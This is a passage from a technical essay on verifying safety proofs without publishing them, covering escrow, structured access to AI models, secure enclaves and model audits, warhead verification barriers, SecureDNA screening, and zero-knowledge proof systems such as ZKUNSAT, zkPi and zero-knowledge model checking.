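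Some of the material remained hazardous after the patches. The company consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full openness and others restraint. It then deposited the sensitive data and code with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The files are in several tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign agreements that include confidentiality terms.

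Nobody managed to build such a system during the H5N1 dispute. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides, but the arrangement sets no deadline for doing so. Microsoft has funded an endowment intended to keep the service running permanently, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Escrow can be useful even if the proof is never published. Vetted scientists, including some the author would not have chosen, can study an unaltered copy of the material for decades. An author who knows that investigators will open the file after an accident also has a strong reason not to lie in it. These benefits matter to people who can get access but do little for everyone else. The committee may turn down a foreign critic, and a successful applicant who finds a mistake may not be free to explain it. The threat of a later investigation also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which are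 probably more common than fraud, so somebody still has to check the proof before people rely on it.

### Access without a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes a way to let people use dangerous AI models without giving them copies. A model is both a file that people can inspect and share and a tool that they can use. A developer can keep the file on her own servers and let others use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or modify it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early language model that approved users could reach only through an online service.

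Shevlane contrasts this with publishing selected parts. Selection works for plain facts, since a country can announce how many warheads it has without revealing anything else. He thinks it works badly for knowledge of how to do something, because there is no "sweet spot" at which readers know enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either couldn't use the chatbot at all or found substitute code online and had all of it. A developer can also close an account, but can't take back published information.

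The world model of an electricity grid is dangerous to publish. If its author removes enough detail to make it harmless, an auditor probably can't use what remains. But the author could let outsiders run their own checker on the whole proof and see only a limited answer, such as "accepted". Shevlane suggests something similar for AI, where academic researchers would test a private model at arm's length and take away only general findings about how it works.

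Derivation checks suit this arrangement very well, because a program does the checking and returns a one-word answer. Statement audits suit it poorly, because no program can tell whether a world model has left out something that matters, such as rain. Artefact matching falls in between, because a program can easily confirm that two pieces of software are identical, but a person has to inspect a physical object such as a water tank.

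Shevlane expects people to object that structured access gives developers too much power, and he answers that other organisations or governments could decide who gets access. They should do so for safety proofs, because an author who controls access to her own proof can exclude her best critics.

### Supervised reading rooms

The simplest form of structured access is a guarded room. Readers leave their phones outside, work on a computer with no network connection, and let a guard inspect their notes before they go. The Geneva meeting on the H5N1 papers was a similar arrangement.

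A reading room is the best of these arrangements for a statement audit, because the auditor can read the whole file and compare its parts. She can also run her own checker, though she may not trust the owner's computer to run it correctly. In that case, she could bring her own machine and leave it for the owner to destroy.

A reading room protects long secrets much better than short ones, because readers can remember short ones after they leave. Nobody can memorise a derivation of a million lines, but anyone can remember that the tank spoils above 2.5 degrees a minute. For a short secret, the owner has to trust the readers as much as if she had sent them the file.

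### Secure enclaves and attestation

An owner can avoid human readers altogether by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and encrypts its memory. This is supposed to keep even the computer's owner from seeing or changing what happens inside. The chip produces an attestation, a signed record that outsiders can use to check which software the enclave loaded. The signing key is supposed never to leave the hardware.

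Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test AI models when the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. The auditor's secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them. An audit has four steps:

1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and rebuild. It creates a fresh encryption key, and the chip signs a record of that software and the key.
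2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and confirm that the enclave loaded the expected software. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test on the model and releases a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The record goes into a public log.

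The public can later use the model inside an enclave that first confirms the model's hash. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model and its score, so the developer can't secretly substitute a different model after the audit.

The same design could serve a withheld proof. The author would load the proof, and a sceptic would load a checker he trusts. The signed record would show that the checker accepted the file as a derivation of a particular statement. If the proof is about software, a customer's enclave could also confirm that it runs the program described in the proof, which covers much of the artefact match. But the record would establish only which program ran on which data and what came out. If the statement is secret too, outsiders learn only that the file proves some statement.

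Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and tested a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in a compressed version that fitted into the available memory. They put 500 prompts to it from each of three sets, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic conversation:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
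| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores, mostly because it required renting a larger machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Based on the numbers in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

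A proof checker would probably suffer less from running in an enclave than a language model would. Checkers normally run on ordinary processors, so moving one into an enclave wouldn't mean giving up a graphics processor, and taking about twice as long would matter little for a check that might take an hour. Memory could be a bigger problem, since some proofs are enormous.

### What hardware attacks mean for attestation

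Everyone who accepts an attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts the secret in every enclave used, and a breach of any one of them is enough to leak it.

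Attacks published since 2025 have shown that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes read the data an enclave was protecting, and in some cases obtain the keys that sign attestations. A person with such a key could sign a record of a check that never took place. Because the signature would be genuine, nobody could detect the forgery from the record alone.

It therefore matters who keeps the machine. The author of a bad proof would want to forge an acceptance, and a dishonest auditor would want to copy the proof, so neither should house the machine. A neutral organisation could keep it in a guarded building. This brings back a trusted third party, but its job is easier than a reviewer's because it only has to keep people away from the machine, not read or understand the proof.

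Unlike a leak, a doubtful check can also be corrected. An attestation identifies the software the enclave loaded, so users can reject versions with known flaws, and the parties can repeat the check on better hardware. An enclave in a rented data centre may therefore be good enough for a proof that is only commercially sensitive, but it would be reckless to keep the details of a pathogen there.

### Information barriers in warhead inspection

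Arms-control researchers have worked on a physical version of the problem for decades. A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince foreign inspectors that the objects it takes apart are real warheads. Measurements that could confirm this would also reveal how the warheads work. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual remedy, an information barrier, which is a layer of electronics or software between the instrument and the inspector that hides the raw data and shows only "pass" or "fail".

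The result depends on what counts as a pass. In one approach, the equipment tests for certain attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The attributes have to describe real warheads, so the list may itself be secret. Someone who writes the specification for a DNA screen has the same difficulty. In the other approach, the equipment compares each object with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Nobody has to write down what a warhead is, but a pass shows only that the object resembles the template, so if the template is a fake, a perfect copy of it will pass.

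*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests finding a template by having inspectors make a surprise visit and choose a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack can be expected to put real warheads on them. The experimental paper from the same year still treats the template's authenticity as an open question, since a complete answer requires classified knowledge of where each warhead has been.

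Auditors of a withheld proof could ask to use the world model that engineers use to run the plant every day, because the owner has good reasons to keep that model accurate. A model written only for the safety proof deserves more suspicion.

Both sides also have to trust the barrier. The host worries that the inspectors' electronics could record secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host's electronics could always show "pass". *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports that trusted barriers had proved difficult to build, and proposes a method that never records the secret data. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet inspect a modern digital chip completely, because its parts are too small. It uses an analogue barrier, which is meant to make the equipment easier to authenticate.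 In a test, the barrier distinguished a depleted uranium fake from a highly enriched uranium object without revealing anything else about the isotopes.

The barriers have worked in laboratories, but no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. So no government has relied on a barrier when a rival had a strong reason to cheat.

### SecureDNA's hidden list

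SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders against a secret list of hazards, is an example of structured access in regular use. Companies need to know whether an order contains a dangerous sequence, but they don't need to read the list. They also want to keep their customers' orders private, so neither side can show its data to the other.

The company's software cuts an order into short pieces and converts each piece *s* into a number *M*(*s*). It raises this number to a secret random power β and sends the result to several key servers. They raise it to the power *k*, a key they hold jointly, and send back *M*(*s*)^(β*k*). The software then removes β, which leaves *M*(*s*)^*k*. A separate database stores every hazard in this same scrambled form, so it can check for a match without access to the original piece or hazard. In the arrangement the SecureDNA paper illustrates, any three of five key servers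 can do the calculation without assembling *k* in one place.

If everyone follows the rules, the parties learn the following:

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Company making the DNA | The order, and whether any piece matches | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | How many pieces the company is screening | The pieces, the list and the result |
| Database | The scrambled list, the number of pieces and which entries match | The order, and what the entries stand for |
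| Curator | The hazards it adds to the list | The orders |

The database also signs a dated record of how many pieces were compared with which version of the list. The company can keep this as evidence that it screened the order. Like an attestation, the record does not show whether the list was any good.

Outsiders can audit the software better than the list. SecureDNA published most of its code, and Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined about 64,000 lines of it in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*. Cryptographers had already proved the abstract method secure, but the analysts found no precise statement of what the whole system was supposed to guarantee, and they had to reconstruct its communication rules partly from the code. They found a weakness in those rules that the proofs hadn't covered. The servers could not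 verify which machine was sending them queries, and this could undermine the limits on how many queries each machine may send. The analysts judged the risk low, and the next version of the software fixed the weakness.

This is a reason to publish everything except the list itself. Sherman and colleagues found the weakness because the code was open. SecureDNA's developers say they rely mainly on monitoring software to catch people probing the list, but Sherman and colleagues could not assess that software because it is secret and they never saw it.

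The list is harder to audit. By design, nobody has to know all of it, since scientists could add new threats without seeing one another's additions. In 2024 all the entries were already public hazards, and a match with one of them came with an explanation, so outsiders could compare much of the list with published sources. But SecureDNA had not released the program that selects the variants of each hazard and generates the database. When Sherman and colleagues raised the secrecy of the list with the developers, the developers replied that it was not very important, partly because most known hazards are public. The secrecy will matter much more if SecureDNA adds hazards that are not yet public.

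### Repeated questions

People who can't read a list can still test it. SecureDNA's developers tested theirs with sequences from every species on the American, European and Australia Group control lists, to confirm that the system caught them all. (The Australia Group is an association of countries that coordinates export controls.) An outside auditor could run the same test with hazards she chose herself.

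But every answer reveals something, even if it seems harmless on its own. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Suppose the owner of the heated tank agrees to say whether the liquid would stay safe with a heater of any given strength, and an inspector knows that the threshold is between 0 and 8 degrees a minute. She asks about 4, then about 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After ten questions she knows the threshold to within a hundredth of a degree a minute.

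A list of DNA sequences is harder to extract, because an answer about one piece reveals little about the others and there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible pieces of thirty letters. But a patient attacker would make educated guesses about which pieces to try, so the key servers limit how many each company may screen in a day. The developers also change the selection of variants from time to time, which makes old answers about them less useful.

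These limits also restrict honest auditors, and a limit strict enough to protect the list can prevent them from finding its gaps. Suppose that 1 per cent of the hazards that should be on a list are missing. An auditor who tests a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63. She needs 299 tests for a 95 per cent chance. If only one hazard in a thousand is missing, she needs about 3,000.

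The servers also cannot distinguish auditors from attackers by their queries, because both are looking for a dangerous sequence that the system accepts. SecureDNA could give trusted auditors a higher query limit, but it would then have to decide whom to trust, as with any reviewer.

A better method would be to run the whole audit in an enclave and release only the total number of missed sequences, as Schnabl and colleagues do with their benchmark totals. An auditor could test 10,000 sequences and learn that the system missed 37. The total can take only 10,001 values, so it reveals no more information than fourteen yes-or-no answers. The auditor wouldn't learn which 37 the system missed, but the curator would need them to fix the list. A lazy curator could add just those 37 and leave similar gaps open, so the auditor would need fresh questions for the next test.

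## Zero-knowledge proofs that a safety proof exists

An enclave can show that a checker accepted a hidden derivation, but only to people who trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show the same thing without special hardware. It is cryptographic evidence that a secret meets a public condition, and it reveals nothing else about the secret. Google has used one to support a claim about quantum circuits without publishing the circuits.

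A zero-knowledge proof shows only that the author has a valid safety proof, a separate proof about a tank or a program.

### A warehouse with three rooms

Suppose the owner of the chemical warehouse now has three rooms and has published the list of reacting pairs. With two rooms, anyone could quickly work out a safe plan from the list. With three, finding a plan can be extremely hard, so the owner may have one that nobody else can find, and he may want to keep it secret. He can still convince an inspector that it exists:

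1. He assigns the colours red, green and blue to the rooms at random. For each chemical, he writes the colour of its room on a card and seals the card in an envelope with the chemical's name on it.
2. The inspector picks any pair from the list.
3. The owner opens those two envelopes, and she checks that the colours differ.
4. He destroys all the cards, assigns the colours again at random, and they repeat the test.

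On a computer, commitments take the place of the envelopes.

The test has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. The first is completeness: an owner with a valid plan can always pass.

The second is soundness, which means that an owner without a valid plan will almost certainly fail. Any plan such an owner uses must put at least one reacting pair in the same room. If the list has 50 pairs, the inspector has at least a 1 in 50 chance of picking such a pair in each round, so the owner's chance of passing 500 rounds is at most 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. For 1,000 rounds, it is at most about 1 in 600 million.

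The third property is zero knowledge. In each round with an honest owner, the inspector sees two different colours chosen at random. She could have produced the same result by drawing two colours from a hat, so she can't work out anything from the test that she couldn't have worked out without it.

A film of the test would convince nobody else, because the owner and the inspector could have agreed on the pairs beforehand. Each sceptic would have to question the owner directly, and he could refuse to meet his harshest critics. Cryptographers can often avoid this by using a hash function to choose the pairs. The owner seals the envelopes for every round at once, and the hash of all the envelopes determines which pairs he must open. He can't predict the choice before he seals them, so anyone can check the record later. This non-interactive version needs more rounds, because a cheating owner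 can keep sealing new envelopes in private until the hash selects pairs that don't expose him.

### Why this works for any formal proof

Checking a derivation is a mechanical calculation. For a derivation of at most a million symbols, it takes a limited number of elementary operations, each involving only a few bits. Computer scientists know how to translate such a calculation into a warehouse problem with three rooms. The list of reacting pairs depends only on the checker, the statement and the million-symbol limit. A safe plan exists exactly when the checker would accept some derivation of the statement within that limit, and anyone who has such a derivation can easily turn it into a plan.

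The owner's test therefore works for every formal proof of bounded length, whatever its subject. *zkPi*, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, cites a 1990 paper whose title sums up the theory: *Everything Provable is Provable in Zero-Knowledge*.

The author must announce the limit because the size of the warehouse depends on it, so outsiders learn roughly how long the derivation could be. A generous limit reveals less but makes the cryptographic proof require more computation.

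The warehouse method is impractical because the translation would be enormous, so researchers have designed more efficient methods for particular kinds of proof. These methods differ in what they keep secret.

### ZKUNSAT and normalized chaining

Many verification tools prove safety by refutation. They write a logical formula that describes a failure, then show that no combination of circumstances makes the formula true. In 2022 Ning Luo and colleagues built ZKUNSAT, which lets someone prove that they have a refutation of a public formula without revealing it.

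The refutation uses a single rule, resolution. Suppose that the valve is open or the alarm sounds, and that the valve is shut or the pump is off. The valve must be either open or shut, so the alarm sounds or the pump is off. Each of these lists of alternatives is a clause. A refutation applies the rule repeatedly until it reaches a clause with no alternatives, which is a contradiction.

Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, explain how ZKUNSAT hides these steps. It turns each clause into a polynomial with one root for each alternative. In a simplified version, "valve open" is 1, "valve shut" is 2, "alarm sounds" is 3 and "pump off" is 4. The two premises are then (*X* − 1)(*X* − 3) and (*X* − 2)(*X* − 4), and the conclusion is (*X* − 3)(*X* − 4). Everything in the first premise except the valve must reappear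 in the conclusion, which the author shows by supplying the factor (*X* − 4) that makes the two sides equal:

(*X* − 1)(*X* − 3) · (*X* − 4) = (*X* − 1) · (*X* − 3)(*X* − 4).

A similar equation covers the second premise. The author commits to all the polynomials, and the sceptic can confirm that the equations hold without seeing the polynomials. The author also fetches the premises from a kind of hidden memory, so the sceptic can't tell which earlier clauses a step uses. She learns only the number of steps and the size of the largest clause.

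ZKUNSAT needs a lot of memory. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested it on 510 refutations of formulas from a 2002 competition for logic solvers, with a 32 GB memory limit. It certified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. They found that intermediate clauses used most of the memory. Modern solvers write a chain of many resolutions as one line, but ZKUNSAT splits the chain up and stores a commitment to the result of each step.

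Keeping the chains whole saves memory but reveals each chain's length. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore make all chains equally long. Suppose the chosen length is 16 and a refutation has chains of 5, 16 and 40 steps. They pad the first to 16 and split the last into three, padding where necessary. The author stores 5 derived clauses instead of 61, but the sceptic has to check 80 steps instead of 61.

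| Chain length | Certified | Out of memory | Out of time (about 7 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original ZKUNSAT) | 220 | 290 | 0 |
| 5 | 317 | 193 | 0 |
| 16 | 357 | 146 | 7 |
| 32 | 339 | 121 | 50 |

With chains of 16, the method certified 62 per cent more refutations than ZKUNSAT. But Karthikeyan and colleagues chose formulas from 2002 because those from modern competitions tend to have much larger proofs, so the method is still far from handling everything solvers can.

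They also warn that the author must choose the chain length without looking at the refutation, because the most efficient length depends on the refutation's longest chain and could reveal how long that chain is. Their second warning is against running the method on the same refutation with several chain lengths. Each run is safe on its own, but a sceptic could combine the results to work out how long the original chains were, much as repeated queries can leak information about SecureDNA's hidden list.

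### ZKSMT

ZKUNSAT handles only statements built from "and", "or" and "not", but most claims about software also involve numbers and functions. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the idea to these richer formulas. One of its examples is a short function that looks up a position in a list and writes a new value there. The formula describes a position that passes the function's safety check but lies outside the list. The refutation, which shows that this can't happen, takes 1,041 steps.

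ZKSMT treats a refutation like a computer program in which each step is an instruction. For each step, it looks up the premises in a committed table, applies the relevant rule, and confirms that the premises come from earlier steps, so the argument isn't circular. To save time, it checks all uses of the same rule together, which reveals how often the refutation uses each rule but not in what order.

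ZKSMT is much faster than running an ordinary checker inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge system. Luick and colleagues tried both on a refutation of only six steps, and ZKSMT took 2 seconds while the ordinary checker took 1 hour and 51 minutes. They also tested ZKSMT on formulas from Boogie, a common tool for verifying software. Most took a few seconds, and the slowest took 39 seconds. The largest refutation they completed, from another collection, had 200,000 steps and took about three hours. Larger ones ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB.

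ZKSMT can also hide the formula. As with a secret statement in an enclave, the sceptic then learns only that the author can refute some formula, which could be a trivial contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining". The author would also have to show that the secret formula describes the program and its specification.

Luick and colleagues envision a larger scheme in which the specification and the executable are public and the source code is secret. The developer would prove that the source code meets the specification and that the executable behaves the same way as the source code. Vendors of cryptographic software to the US government could then avoid showing their source code to auditors. So far ZKSMT covers only the refutation, and Luick and colleagues leave proving that the executable matches the source code to future work.

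### zkPi

Refutations work for claims that software can settle automatically. For harder theorems, people use proof languages such as Lean, and zkPi can show that an author has a Lean proof of a public theorem without revealing the proof.

Lean checks a proof by breaking it down into many small judgements. For example, the judgement that *f*(*a*) is a number follows from the judgements that *f* turns numbers into numbers and that *a* is a number. The author writes out the complete tree of judgements as a secret input, and the cryptographic proof shows that each one follows from the ones below it. This is easier than running Lean's own checker in zero knowledge, because the checker has to build the tree itself.

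The resulting cryptographic proof is always 240 bytes long, and anyone can check it without contacting the author. Laufer and colleagues needed about four minutes to produce one for the theorem that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains two pigeons. ZKUNSAT would need a separate refutation for each number of pigeons, and the refutations grow exponentially with that number. A proof that a sorting program works correctly took 49 minutes to produce and 26 seconds to check. The preparations took several more hours, but an author can reuse them for other proofs up to the same size.

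Laufer and colleagues also tested zkPi on a sample of 2,000 theorems from two libraries for the older Lean 3, allowing 30 minutes and 64 GB of memory for each. zkPi handled 57.9 per cent of those from Lean's standard library, but 14.1 per cent of those from mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. More than half of the mathlib theorems ran out of memory, partly because zkPi proves each theorem from first principles, while Lean can rely on earlier theorems. Another 23 per cent failed because their proofs used features that zkPi doesn't support, most commonly quotient types, which mathematicians use to treat different objects as equal. zkPi also lacks some forms of recursive data and requires authors to rewrite definitions that apply at several levels of Lean's hierarchy of types.

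The libraries contain mainly mathematical proofs, and safety proofs for real programs can be much longer. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that zkPi needs more work before it can handle complex safety properties. zkPi is also, in effect, another proof checker with its own version of Lean's rules. A bug could make it accept a false theorem, as bugs in Lean have done, and outsiders could not find the mistake by reading the derivation.

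The cryptographic proof still leaks upper limits on the derivation's size, along with the axioms it assumes and the definitions of the data types it uses. These definitions are often public anyway, but an unusual data type in a secret design could reveal something about how the design works.

zkPi can hide a program too, if the theorem describes only what the program must do. Laufer and colleagues did this for a function that removes duplicates from a list. The function was part of the secret Lean proof, and the public theorem said only that the output has no duplicates and contains the same values as the input. But this shows only that the author knows some function with this property. A customer can't tell whether it is the function in the product she bought.

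### Zero-Knowledge Model Checking

A customer needs to know that the proof is about one particular system, even if she can't see that system. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, presents a method designed around this requirement. Model checking verifies systems that move from one state to another, such as controllers and communication protocols. The system's author publishes a specification, a certificate and a commitment to the secret system. A cryptographic proof then shows that the certificate is valid for the committed system.

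The certificate is a ranking function, which gives each state a number. Suppose a heater has three states, Full, Half and Off, and the specification is that it eventually goes off and stays off. In secret, the heater goes from Full to Half, from Half to Off, and then remains at Off. The certificate gives Full the number 2, Half the number 1 and Off the number 0. It is valid under three conditions:

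1. Every starting state has a finite number.
2. The number never rises from one state to the next.
3. The number falls whenever the heater leaves a state in which it was on.

A whole number that starts at 2 and never goes below 0 can fall at most twice, so the heater can be on for at most two steps.

More complicated specifications need a small public monitor that checks the system for violations. The ranking function assigns a number to every combination of a system state and a monitor state. This lets the method handle any specification in linear temporal logic, a language for claims about what always or eventually happens. One of the tests proves that a network protocol never waits forever for a reply.

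#### The explicit-state scheme

Berrang and colleagues describe two ways to check the conditions in secret. In the explicit-state scheme, both sides first list every conceivable step that would break a condition. The heater has nine conceivable steps, counting those that stay in the same state, and five of them are forbidden: Full to Full, Half to Half, Half to Full, Off to Half and Off to Full. The author must then show that the secret system contains none of them.

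The prover commits to a polynomial that equals 1 for every step the system can take and 0 for every other step. The cryptographic proof shows that this polynomial is 0 for all five forbidden steps. A similar check covers the starting states.

This works for any system with finitely many states, and the proof for each polynomial stays tiny however large the system is. But the work grows with the square of the number of states, since a system with a thousand states has a million conceivable steps. The scheme also needs public parameters that somebody generates from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Berrang and colleagues assume an honest setup, for instance one in which many people generate the number jointly and no one knows all of it.

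#### The symbolic scheme on the heated tank

The symbolic scheme avoids listing states by describing the system with linear inequalities. For example, in a simplified version of the heated tank, the controller reads the temperature once a minute in whole degrees. Let *x* be the deviation at one reading and *y* the deviation at the next. The secret rule is that at most half the deviation remains after a minute and the heater adds at most 1 degree, so 2*y* − *x* ≤ 2.

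The liquid still spoils at 5 degrees. The certificate gives the number 0 to every deviation up to 3 and infinity to everything above. The starting deviation is at most 1, so it has a finite number. The author then only has to show that the tank can't go from 3 degrees or less to 4 or more in one step. If it could, three inequalities would hold together:

- 2*y* − *x* ≤ 2 (the secret rule)
- *x* ≤ 3 (public)
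- −*y* ≤ −4 (public)

Adding the first inequality, the second and twice the third cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −3, which is false. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory set of linear inequalities has multipliers, here 1, 1 and 2, that produce a false inequality in this way. The author commits to the secret rule and the multipliers, and the cryptographic proof shows that the resulting sum is false.

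A sceptic learns that the committed tank never gets more than 3 degrees too warm, but not how fast it cools or how strong its heater is. The method does not yet cover the original tank model, in which the temperature changes continuously, because Berrang and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work.

A realistic system produces thousands of such conditions, and proving them one at a time would be slow. Berrang and colleagues multiply each condition by a different power of a random number *r* and add the results, so that one check covers them all. The sum also contains mixed terms, which combine parts of two conditions and which the author supplies. If three conditions used the powers 0, 1 and 2, the mixed term from the first and third would have the same power, *r*², as the second condition's own term, and a dishonest author could hide an error there. The scheme therefore uses powers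 such as 0, 1, 3 and 4, no three of which are evenly spaced.

#### Test systems and costs

Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes on models of three ordinary systems: a protocol for opening a network connection, DHCP (which computers use to request a network address), and a scheduler that gives several processes their turns. They allowed two hours and 64 GB of memory for each case.

| System | States | Explicit-state: prove / verify | Symbolic: prove / verify |
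|---|---|---|---|
| DHCP, smaller case | about 3,600 | 1 min / 38 s, after 31 min to list forbidden steps | 25 min / 3 min |
| DHCP, largest case | about 2 million | not run; smaller cases had already taken over 2 hours | 25 min / 3 min |
| Scheduler, 4 processes | about 315 | 0.7 s / 0.3 s, after 1 min of listing | 68 min / 8 min |
| Scheduler, 5 processes | about 1,200 | 12 s / 3 s, after 33 min of listing | out of memory |

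The explicit-state scheme could handle about 2¹² states and the symbolic scheme about 2²¹. But the symbolic scheme's running time depends on the number of conditions, not the number of states. Both DHCP cases in the table have 2,847 conditions, so they took equally long. Another DHCP case has only about 22,000 states but 4,689 conditions, and it took 41 minutes to prove and 4 to verify. The scheduler with five processes has few states but 38,427 conditions.

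These times are usable for a proof that an author produces once. But the systems are small, and a large industrial controller could easily exceed both limits. The symbolic scheme also handles only systems that linear inequalities can describe, which rules out many physical processes.

### What the public parts give away

A reader can learn about the hidden system from the specification and the certificate without breaking the cryptography. In the heater example, assume that the heater can start in any state and always has at least one possible next state. A reader who knows only the three states has to consider 7³, or 343, possible systems. The specification reduces these to 5, and the certificate reduces them to 3. The reader then knows that Half and Off each lead only to Off.

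Berrang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the extreme case, the specification or certificate fits only one system, so anyone who can verify the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. They leave it to the user to choose a specification and certificate that avoid such leaks, and say that preventing them systematically is an open problem.

In the network connection example, the public certificate is a formula that contains the number of attempts so far and the remaining delay, so a reader learns that the secret system tracks both. This is harmless for a standard protocol, but for a weapon or a pathogen facility, the list of variables alone might be valuable.

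An author can reveal less by using a looser certificate. In the tank example, a limit of 3 degrees revealed less than one close to 2. But a certificate that is too loose may also fit unsafe systems, and would then prove nothing. Also hiding the certificate would stop it from leaking information, but the specification would still leak some, because it has to be public for people to know what has been proved.

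### Which checks remain

All these methods replace the derivation check. A sceptic no longer has to read the derivation or trust the author's word that a checker accepted it, but she must trust the cryptographic assumptions, the software that implements the method and, for some methods, the people who ran the setup. If someone later finds a bug in the checker's rules, only the author can produce a new cryptographic proof.

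Both methods still require a statement audit. With zkPi the whole theorem is public, so critics can examine it, although they lose the clues that Paulson finds in a readable derivation. With Zero-Knowledge Model Checking they can examine the specification but not the secret system, which in the tank example includes the world model. If its author forgot that the heater can jam, the cryptographic proof would still be valid, but only for a tank whose heater never jams.

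An author could also cheat by committing to a system that can't take any steps. Such a system breaks none of the conditions, so the proof would succeed.

The commitment only partly establishes the artefact match. It prevents the author from substituting another system after the proof, but somebody who can see both the committed system and the machine in the factory still has to confirm that they are the same. An enclave could do this for software, provided the author also shows that the running program behaves like the model in the proof.

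### When the statement is secret

Some specifications are too dangerous to publish, such as a complete list of the DNA sequences that a screening system must reject. A cryptographic proof can still show that the system rejects every sequence on a committed list without revealing the list. This proof alone doesn't show outsiders that the system is safe, because the committed list might be empty.

The author can make the claim more informative by publicly proving some facts about the secret list. For example, a cryptographic proof could show that the list has at least 10,000 entries and includes every sequence on the published export-control lists. This would rule out an empty list and some careless omissions. The proof couldn't show that the list contains every dangerous sequence, because "dangerous" has no formal definition.

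Trusted reviewers would have to make that judgement. They could read the list, report what they think is missing, and include the list's commitment in their verdict. The author could then use the same commitment in a cryptographic proof that the screening system enforces the list. Outsiders would still depend on the reviewers' knowledge of biology, but the reviewers wouldn't need to see the system's code or understand the derivation. If the author later updated the system but not the list, she could produce a new cryptographic proof without another review.

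## Google's withheld quantum circuits as a test case

Researchers had mostly tested zero-knowledge disclosure on security flaws that were already public. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team used it for a discovery of its own. The team had found a way to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods, and it published zero-knowledge proofs about the method while keeping the method secret. In April, a security company produced an equally convincing proof of an impossible result. By early June, a researcher in France had published a method that needed about the same resources as Google's.

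### The attack and its cost

Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. To make a pair of keys, a user picks a secret number *k*, adds a fixed point to itself *k* times, and publishes the resulting point. Anyone who knows *k* can spend the user's money. Computing the published point takes only a few hundred additions, because a computer can keep doubling a point. Working back from that point to *k* would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best known method, which is too many to be feasible. A large quantum computer could find *k* quickly with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

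No such computer exists yet, and when one could be built depends partly on how big it has to be. Shor's algorithm runs as a quantum circuit, a fixed sequence of operations on quantum bits, or qubits. Engineers measure the resources it needs mainly by the number of logical qubits, which are its error-corrected memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that largely determine how long it takes.

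In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two quantum circuits for attacking the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 and 70 million. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with half a million physical qubits could find a secret key from the public key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it is recorded.

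### Google's reasons for secrecy

The same team had published its circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem, in full. Babbush and colleagues say they withheld the new circuits because of the growing risk that attackers could use a detailed design. They still wanted to publish the computing resources an attack would need, because people who overestimate them may wait too long to replace their cryptography. They compare withholding the circuits to the embargoes that security researchers place on the details of software flaws. Replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes much longer than patching a program, so they considered it reasonable to withhold the details.

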